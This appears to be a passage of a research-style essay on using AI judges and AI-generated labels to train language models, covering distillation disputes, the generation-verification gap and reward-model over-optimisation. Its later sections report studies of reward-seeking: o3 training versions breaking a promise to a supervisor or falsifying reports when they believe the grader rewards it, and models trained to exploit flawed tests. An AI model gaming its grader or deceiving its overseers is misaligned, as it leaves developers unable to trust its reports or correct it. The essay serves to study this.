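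In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They argued in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had extracted data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

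*China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (AP, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry dismissed the claims as groundless and called distillation a common practice. The ministry also claimed that American companies' research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* in the state newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP, though Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation.

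The agencies gave many details about which models the companies used, but did not estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out months after V3 and R1 first appeared, so the two could only have contributed to later versions.

Lambert disputes the claim about Kimi K3 in *How distillation is used today* (2026), arguing that Fable 5 came out too late to influence that model much. Distillation helps most with the supervised fine-tuning at the start of post-training, especially in subjects where the developer has little data. The developer still has to generate and filter more data afterwards and run a great deal of reinforcement learning, which now contributes more to final performance than it used to. Also, the strongest model is often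 not the best teacher.

In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an earlier post on the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had about 20 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were enough only for a small experiment.

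Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also thinks that distillation mainly provides a starting point. Reinforcement learning needs some early successes, and distilled reasoning supplies them. Without it, a developer could sample many answers from its own model, fine-tune on the correct ones and repeat, but this takes more compute. DeepSeek had already trained a version of R1 directly from a base model without distilled reasoning. Lambert and Beren have both trained models on other models' outputs, so they know the method well but have an interest in keeping it acceptable.

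In the Reuters article *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Cutting off access would test these claims better. Anthropic reported early signs that new safeguards had reduced distillers' data collection by 90–99%. DeepSeek and Moonshot then reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that no public technical evidence confirms this. If the reports are right, the companies valued these models' outputs enough to go to considerable trouble for them, but that does not show how the companies would have fared without any such outputs.

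US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that Chinese developers who distil American models "can never get ahead of us". History partly supports this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* attributes modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models to OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute than most of their competitors. But Lambert gives a counterexample from inside Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

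A student can overtake its teacher if the developer adds information the teacher lacked. Suppose a teacher solves 60% of a set of problems and a program removes its wrong solutions. The student then trains only on correct solutions and may solve more than 60%. The improvement comes from the checking, and a leading developer can use the same method on its own model's answers.

### Giving an equal judge an advantage

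At the frontier, the judge is often a copy of the policy. It can still judge better than the policy writes if it has something that the policy lacked while writing:

- A reference answer, which reduces the judge's task to a comparison. Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge the correct answer in 10% of prompts, and the policy's accuracy stayed stable through long training. With only 1%, it fell slightly.
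- Tools, such as a program that runs the policy's code or a search engine that finds the source it cites.
- More thinking time, which made Qwen3-1.7B a useful judge of its own mathematics answers.
- Several votes, either from judges or from repeated attempts at the same problem.
- Information hidden from the policy, such as the hints that Cursor used to train Composer 2.5, a method that Lambert's textbook calls self-distillation.

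Reference answers usually come from people, and tools help only where they can check some part of the work. Letting the labelling model reason for longer or collecting more votes on each judgement requires only compute, so these two methods best fit the argument for automated post-training.

Labelling by vote improves a policy only on problems where its most common answer is already right. Gorbett and Shirazi describe methods that sample many answers to a problem, treat the most common one as correct and reward the policy for giving it. Suppose that a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. With 32 samples, the most common answer is almost always right, and training can raise the policy's accuracy on this problem to nearly 100%. But if the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the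 most common answer is usually wrong, and training makes the policy worse.

Across a set of problems, a single answer might be right 45% of the time, while the most common answer is right on 60% of problems. Training on the majority vote can then raise accuracy to about 60%, though it could go higher if what the policy learns on some problems helps it with others. Taking more samples makes the vote more consistent but doesn't change which answer the policy is most likely to give.

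### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the advantage by how much a judge improves a policy's answers when it filters them. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of the policy's answers, such as the share that are correct. A judge $g$ gives each answer a score $s_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. The filtered policy $\pi_g$ is

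$$\pi_g(y\mid x)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,w\big(s_g(x,y)\big)$$

where the symbol $\propto$ means that the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest case, $w$ is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. The generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(\pi,g)=J(\pi_g)-J(\pi)$$

A policy that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. For each prompt, this is the gain divided by the largest gain possible:

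$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(\pi,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\left[\frac{J_x(\pi_g)-J_x(\pi)}{u_{\max}-J_x(\pi)}\right]$$

where $J_x$ is the average quality of answers to prompt $x$ and $u_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality.

A good judge can have a small gap if the policy rarely succeeds. If the policy solves a share $p$ of problems, and the judge passes a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, the share of passed answers that are correct is

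$$\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it grades 1,000 answers from a policy that solves 20% of problems, it passes 180 of the 200 correct answers and 160 of the 800 wrong ones, so 53% of the passed answers are right. If the policy solves only 1% of problems, the judge passes 9 of the 10 correct answers and 198 of the 990 wrong ones, so about 4% of the passed answers are right. The table applies the same judge to four policies, assuming that all problems are equally hard for any given policy.

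| Policy's accuracy | Passed answers that are right | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 0.03 |
| 20% | 53% | 33 points | 0.41 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 0.64 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 0.76 |

If only 1% of the policy's answers are right, the judge would have to pass fewer than 1% of the wrong ones for even half of the answers it passes to be right. The hardest problems therefore need a far more reliable judge than problems the policy can often solve, and new abilities would have to come from those hardest problems.

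Reinforcement learning tolerates more errors than this suggests, as long as they are random. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Correct answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so at 1% accuracy the overall average is 0.207. Training compares each answer's reward with that average, so it still favours correct answers, although it has few of them to learn from. But if the 198 wrong answers passed because they share a feature, such as a confident tone, every wrong answer with that feature earns 1. These answers earn more than correct ones and are about twenty times as common, so the policy learns to sound confident.

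### Measurements of the gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each problem, they sampled 128 answers and had a model check each one. With nearly every method of checking, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their own answers on two standard sets of mathematics problems, although they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models gained when they wrote out their reasoning before judging each answer.

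With some methods of checking, the relative gap rose steadily with the compute used for pre-training. Part of this trend would appear even if larger models were no better at judging, because the relative gap in the table rises with the policy's accuracy even though the judge stays the same. Either way, the models with the most pre-training had the most to gain from labelling their own work, which counts against the idea that automated labelling makes pre-training less important.

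On Sudoku puzzles with four rows and four columns, only the largest models gained much from filtering their own answers, even though checking a finished grid takes much less work than filling one in. Filtering raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters from 8.8% to 25.8%, but did almost nothing for versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer, which could not check the grids reliably. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier and limited answers to 512 tokens, so current models would not need to be nearly as large to check these puzzles.

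On 3,610 factual questions, filtering improved accuracy by less than one point, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues concluded that a model either knows a fact or does not, so checking adds little. In *The Future of Facts*, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to recognise them.

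GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little had been written about a fact, the models could neither state nor recognise the right number. With more coverage they could recognise it but not state it, and with the most coverage they could do both.

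Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers that models had to reject, while Song and colleagues used wrong answers that each model had generated itself. A judge that is a copy of the policy faces the second task, which is harder because the model already gave those answers enough probability to produce them. The newer study still shows that a model can contain knowledge that rarely appears in its answers, and rewards could help bring that knowledge out.

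It also found that after training on an updated fact, models gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A judge with this fault might accept both Zuma and Ramaphosa as the current South African president, so training on its labels would not teach the policy which answer is current.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish these factual gaps from computational ones, as in sudoku, and aesthetic ones, as when a reader recognises great prose but cannot write it. Language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own even when they cannot match it. Aesthetic gaps could matter a lot for training on open-ended work, but they are the hardest to measure because there are no correct answers to count.

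### Training on a model's own judgement

If a model improves by learning from its own verdicts, it could in principle judge the improved answers and repeat the process. Suppose the judge from the earlier example kept the same error rates and training reproduced the filtered answers exactly. A policy that began with 20% of its answers correct would reach 53% after one round, 83% after two and 96% after three.

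Song and colleagues found that the gains ended much sooner. When they repeated the process with Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models did not keep improving for longer. A judge that passes the same wrong answers each time cannot keep the same error rates, because those are the wrong answers that remain after filtering. If its verdicts never changed, it would stop helping after one round, with the policy at 53%. Real judges' verdicts vary somewhat from one attempt to the next, which may be why they keep helping a little longer.

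The models' answers also became less varied. If a judge rejects an unusual but correct answer, training makes the policy less likely to produce it again, so there are fewer kinds of answer to choose from in later rounds.

Some of the apparent improvement came from learning the required answer format rather than from better reasoning. After one round, the two smaller models scored higher than the filtered answers they had learned from, because they had also learned this format. Learning the format may also explain part of the large gain that Rentschler and Roberts reported for a model trained on its own verdicts, since a program had to extract that model's final answer from a box.

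That experiment also tested whether the judge improves along with the policy, as AlphaZero's training loop required. In one version the policy's current parameters supplied the verdicts, and in another a frozen copy from the start of training did. The results hardly differed, so the policy's improvement did not produce a noticeably better judge. Rentschler and Roberts also tried averaging the verdicts of four different models, but accuracy still collapsed in long training runs.

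A model can even be trained without verdicts, by rewarding answers whose tokens it predicts with more confidence. Gorbett and Shirazi compared this method with their probability-based rewards, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy.

| Source of the reward | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| A model with random parameters | 55.8% |
| The policy's own confidence | 58.0% |
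| The original model's probabilities | 63.0% |
| The strongest outside model's probabilities | 70.0% |

Training on confidence did only slightly better than the control with random parameters. Using a separate, more capable model helped most, but this is a form of distillation, so it is unavailable for training the most capable models. The policies in this study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may have more useful knowledge to draw on.

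### Learning from a weaker labeller

A policy can sometimes outperform the model that labelled its training data, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. Suppose a weak labeller mislabels a random 20% of solutions. A stronger model cannot find a pattern in the errors, but it can find one in the correct labels, so it may learn to tell good solutions from bad ones more accurately than its labeller. If the labeller instead makes a mistake whenever a problem contains a negative number, the stronger model can learn to make the same mistake.

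Song and colleagues tested every combination of larger and smaller judges and policies within two model families. The gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the policy, because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to detect. With a small judge and a large policy, the gap was not always positive. Suppose a policy solves 80% of problems, and the judge passes 90% of its correct answers and, because the mistakes are subtle, 80% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the answers that pass raises accuracy to just 82% or so. If the judge passed right and wrong answers equally often, filtering would not raise accuracy at all.

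Rentschler and Roberts had more success on grade-school problems. Their judges for a 4-billion-parameter policy included an older Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the choice of judge affected accuracy less than the choice of policy did. With two other small judges, accuracy rose and then began to fall as training continued. A small model can often check the arithmetic in these problems, so the result is weak evidence about research or long software projects, where a small model may be unable to assess the work at all.

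### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

People who expect AI to automate difficult work often rely on the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. In writing about how to supervise AI systems that are smarter than people, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the example of a research paper, which takes months or years to write but only a couple of hours to judge. He accepted that this advantage has limits and that GPT-2 could not reliably detect deliberate deception by GPT-4.

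A critic on LessWrong thought the example was wrong because a reader may recognise a bad paper in two hours but can need much longer to tell a good one from a merely plausible one. In psychology, researchers built on findings for years before attempts to repeat the experiments failed. In AI, outsiders still did not know a year after DPO appeared, and after dozens of papers, whether it was better than older methods for training leading models. Judging such work requires predicting whether its ideas will prove useful, as well as checking its calculations.

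The critic's main objection is that evaluation may be somewhat easier than generation in most fields without being easy enough for an automated process to produce reliable labels. The judge in the earlier example is 4.5 times as likely to pass a correct answer as a wrong one, whatever the policy's accuracy. But when the policy solves only 1% of problems, about 96% of the answers the judge passes are wrong.

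The critic also suggested why an unreliable judge might be good enough for research. A developer can run many AI systems at once, let them pursue hundreds of ideas and use the follow-up work to see which hold up. The developer then relies on many later results instead of one difficult judgement, so this works best where experiments are quick and mistakes do little harm. If a result takes a year, the policy's reward would be delayed by a year.

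## What happens when a model is trained hard against an AI judge

A judge that ranks ordinary answers well can still fail during reinforcement learning, because training moves the policy away from ordinary answers. Each update makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly only because the judge is wrong about them. Over-optimisation begins when the judge's score keeps rising but true quality starts to fall. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument's third premise is that AI labels stay useful under this kind of training.

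### Measuring over-optimisation

To plot over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's answers at many points in training, which would take a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained much smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

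They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point as

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before any optimisation. They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy's parameters alone, and its distance depends only on $n$:

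$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking from 10 answers gives a distance of about 1.2, and picking from 1,000 gives about 2.4.

With the gold score set to zero at the start, two simple formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. Each method has its own values, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty. The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, which is at

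$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-$n$. The gold score then peaks at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The table shows the gold score along that curve, in standard deviations.

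| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 55 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.39 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.02 |

By a distance of 20, training has undone nearly all of the improvement. The proxy's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to the distance, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline. Stopping too early loses much less of the possible gain than stopping too late. In this example, stopping at 5 loses 6% of it, and stopping at 15 loses 41%.

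Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy choosing from 10 answers picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Choosing from 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Choosing from 30,000, it picked a reply about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than "A sponge".

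The KL penalty in the standard pipeline is meant to limit this kind of drift. In these experiments it had only the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score at a given distance was the same with or without the penalty, so it did not raise the peak gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Methods without a separate reward model over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

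### Random errors and unfamiliar answers

Random errors in a judge's scores cannot by themselves make quality fall. Suppose that the score an answer receives is its true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and that both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

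If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer with a score of 2 has an expected quality of 1. The policy's answers improve half as much as their scores do, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps readers. Ordinary agreement tests can miss this fault because they use typical answers.

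The difference matters for ensembles, in which several judges score each answer and the policy trains on their average score. In the example above, four judges with independent errors would cut the variance of the noise to a quarter, so an answer with an average score of 2 would have an expected quality of 1.6. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the expected quality would be 1.23. Averaging doesn't remove a fault that all the judges share, which may be why averaging four models' verdicts did not prevent the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw in long runs.

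### Larger reward models and more labels

A larger reward model is harder to exploit. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects because it appears in an exponent. In the example with a peak at 7.4, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak to a distance of 20 and double the best gold score to 3.0.

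Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one exploited the judge at about the same rate. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less from the training. The comparison covered only two sizes and no model later than the GPT-3 family, so it is weak evidence about policies that can reason about how their answers will be graded.

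More preference data helped as well. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since added the amount of preference data to the formula. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the new formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results.

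These findings support the argument for automated labelling, since cheap AI labels let a developer train a reward model on more data, which makes it more robust. But the gold model both supplied the labels and defined the truth, so the labels were never wrong. A real AI labeller has biases, and a reward model trained on more of its labels will reproduce those biases more exactly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for human labels, which can differ from what people really want. Their curves therefore leave out any over-optimisation caused by errors in the labels.

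### Refreshing the judge

Developers can also stop before the peak, collect labels on the policy's new answers, train a new reward model and continue. Meta did this with human preferences in the 14 rounds of collection for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

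The extra term raises the score by $\beta d\log k$, which makes the peak $k$ times as high and moves it $k$ times as far out. In the example, four rounds would put the peak at a distance of about 30 and raise its gold score from 1.48 to 5.9.

This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that later rounds bring as much improvement as early ones. Neither assumption can hold forever, and the formula must fail when rounds become very short. The calculation still explains why refreshing the reward model can achieve what a stronger KL penalty could not, since each new reward model is trained on the kind of answer the policy now writes.

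Whitehouse and colleagues tested part of this idea with reasoning judges. Their 32-billion-parameter judge worked better when they trained it on answers from the model it would score than on another model's answers. Trained this way, it also worked better than a prompted GPT-OSS-120B, which is larger and had supplied the training labels. Matching the judge to the model it scores evidently matters, as well as the judge's size. However, the answers came from that model before its reinforcement learning began, so the experiment does not show how much more a developer would gain by updating the judge during the run.

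### Reasoning judges in longer runs

Whitehouse and colleagues plot 800 steps of training a policy against their judge. The policy finished about eight points higher in mathematics. These scores are a good test for over-optimisation because they come from competitions with known answers, not from the judge, so the gain was a real improvement.

The reasoning judge's advantage over a conventional reward model was smaller on most open-ended requests. The table gives the trained policies' win rates on two public chatbot benchmarks.

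| Test | Conventional reward model, 8 billion parameters | Reasoning judge, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 47.2% | 49.2% |
| ArenaHard 2.0, hard prompts | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing | 8.5% | 14.7% |

Both benchmarks use language models to decide the winner. A policy that has learned to write text that one language model rates highly may get high ratings from another for the same reasons, so these gains are weaker evidence of quality than the mathematics scores. The two judges differ in size as well as method.

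Rentschler and Roberts found the opposite on easier problems, where long training with a copy of the policy as judge erased the early gain. Giving the judge the correct answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this, which suggests that people can preserve the gains of a long run by supplying a fairly small number of answers. This is harder for tasks with no correct answer.

Whitehouse and colleagues used a judge nearly 20 times as large as the policy and trained it on labels from a still larger model, while Rentschler and Roberts used a judge with no advantage over the policy. A leading developer is closer to the second situation, because it has no model 20 times as large as its best policy.

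### Why a fault can appear late

A policy can train against a flawed judge for a long time before the flaw makes a visible difference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning will amplify. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of a policy's answers (here $\pi$ is a number, not the policy itself), and that answers with the behaviour earn $g$ more reward on average than answers without it. The log-odds of the behaviour, $L=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, then change at the rate

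$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $t$ is training time and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ makes rare behaviours spread very slowly at first. It is 0.0099 when a behaviour appears in 1% of answers and 0.25, about 25 times as large, when it appears in 50%. If a behaviour that the judge overrates takes 100 steps to grow from 10% of answers to 50%, the equation implies that it took about 710 steps to grow from 1% to 10% and about 6,800 to grow from 0.1% to 1%. A developer who tested a judge for 1,000 steps might therefore see nothing wrong. The calculation assumes that the reward gap is constant and that related behaviours don't speed up the growth, so the numbers would differ in a real run.

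The report compares the equation's predictions with results from 318 post-training runs. It finds that combining a behaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning with its reward advantage gives a better prediction of how the behaviour will change than prevalence alone. A developer can estimate both from a sample of answers before starting an expensive run, but only for behaviours that somebody has thought to count.

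A behaviour can spread even if it does not cause higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, another result from evolutionary theory, to features inside a model. The equation splits the change in a trait's average level into a part due to selection, as training makes answers with the trait more or less common, and a part due to changes in the trait's level within the answers themselves. The researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics for 20 steps and removed the second part by holding each answer's trait scores fixed. A feature's correlation with reward at the start helped predict whether it became more or less common, but not how much it changed. If correct answers happen to sound confident, training can make a policy sound more confident in general, including when it is wrong.

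*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a general framework of this kind, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines. They want developers to be able to find and change the pressure that produces an undesirable trait, instead of training against the trait after it appears.

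### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can learn to exploit a specific bias in one judge, such as a bias towards long answers. It could also learn a more general strategy, which researchers call reward-seeking, of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Here, a grader is any program or model that automatically scores a model's outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the user wants whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

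Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and training manuals. Some described a grader that prefers one coding style, for instance double quotation marks. The rest described users or OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite style.
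2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often each used the style.

The styles are matters of taste, so the tasks themselves give no reason to choose one. The measure is the gap

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

where $p_1$ is how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader prefers that style and the other party prefers the alternative, and $p_2$ is how often it uses the same style when the preferences are swapped. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. If it uses double quotation marks 80% of the time when the grader is supposed to like them and 50% when the other party is, the gap is about 1.4.

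The researchers first tried this on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leadership and users, respectively. The method correctly identified whom the first two had been trained to please. The version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leanings.

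They then studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later stages sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which served as a control. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little.

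In another test, finishing a task conflicted with being honest. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader favoured.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
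|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model behaved well or badly depending largely on what it thought the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model could falsify reports to avoid bad consequences. The models tested were intermediate versions of o3, and the researchers had planted their beliefs about the grader, so the percentages do not describe how the released model behaved. The experiment shows what long training against graders can do, but the grader in the documents was a code-grading system for verifiable rewards, so the results do not show whether AI judges produce more or less reward-seeking than programs do.

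*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on an open model, Olmo 3, using published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase. This was a course project on one family of models. Olmo 3 is probably less capable than o3 and had less reinforcement learning, either of which could explain the difference. The finding is still a reason not to assume that every reinforcement-learning run produces the increase.

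*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a simplified mathematical model, hypothesises that training on more varied tasks could make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. The reason is that working out what a grader rewards helps with every grader, unlike a trick that suits only one. If this holds outside the simplified model, developers who use AI judges to extend reinforcement learning to many more kinds of task would also strengthen the incentive to seek reward.

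Training that rewards cheating makes models shift further towards a grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to versions of two open models that others had trained to exploit flawed tests. On one coding style, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment that Anthropic ran in August 2026. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on many other graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests that did not involve grading. The bad behaviour could return on the same kind of request when the model was told in the prompt that a grader would score it and the grader was clearly visible.

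### Reducing reward-seeking

A better judge narrows the gap between what earns a high score and what the developer wants, so a model does less harm by pursuing the score. But it does not necessarily remove reward-seeking. If the model correctly predicts what the judge rewards, it gets full marks, and training does not push it to change its strategy. Its behaviour may differ from what the developer wants only when the judge makes a mistake or when nobody is grading.

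Reading a model's reasoning only partly reveals whether it is thinking about the grader. The two o3 versions in the honesty tests wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of that model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In another Claude model, Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

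OpenAI has tried rewarding good conduct directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the company mixed a small share of realistic conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded qualities such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the grader), deception, flattery and health. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking.

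This is promising because the extra data made up so little of the training. But a reward-seeking model that recognises a safety benchmark can do well on it for the wrong reason. Testing the improved model with planted beliefs about the grader, as in the o3 experiment, would be a more convincing check.

### Karpathy's objection

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that a reward model is "just a vibe check". In his view, it scores what human raters tend to like rather than whether an answer solves the problem. The model being trained soon learns to exploit the difference, so developers could not run reinforcement learning from human feedback for very long. He added that tasks such as summarising an article or telling a joke had no clear measure of success like winning a game, and that nobody had convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning for language models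 in open-ended work like this.

Part of this was out of date within months, when o1 and R1 showed that language models could gain a great deal from reinforcement learning. But R1's rewards came mostly from programs, which provide the kind of objective reward that Karpathy had found missing elsewhere. Reasoning judges have since extended training to mathematics problems that a simple program cannot check, and independent tests confirm the gains. When a judge follows a derivation line by line, its score reflects more than how good the answer looks.

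The objection still holds for summaries, jokes and most advice, even when AI replaces the human raters. A reward model trained on AI preferences learns what another language model rates highly. Rubrics and written principles make the standard more explicit, but someone still has to choose the criteria, and a policy can satisfy all of them with an answer that readers find useless. Larger judges, labels on the policy's latest answers and occasional correct answers can all let training continue for longer. In open-ended work, the judge's score can't show when training has gone on too long, so developers still need people to compare the policy's answers as it proceeds.

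## Checkable tasks, training environments and the human work that remains

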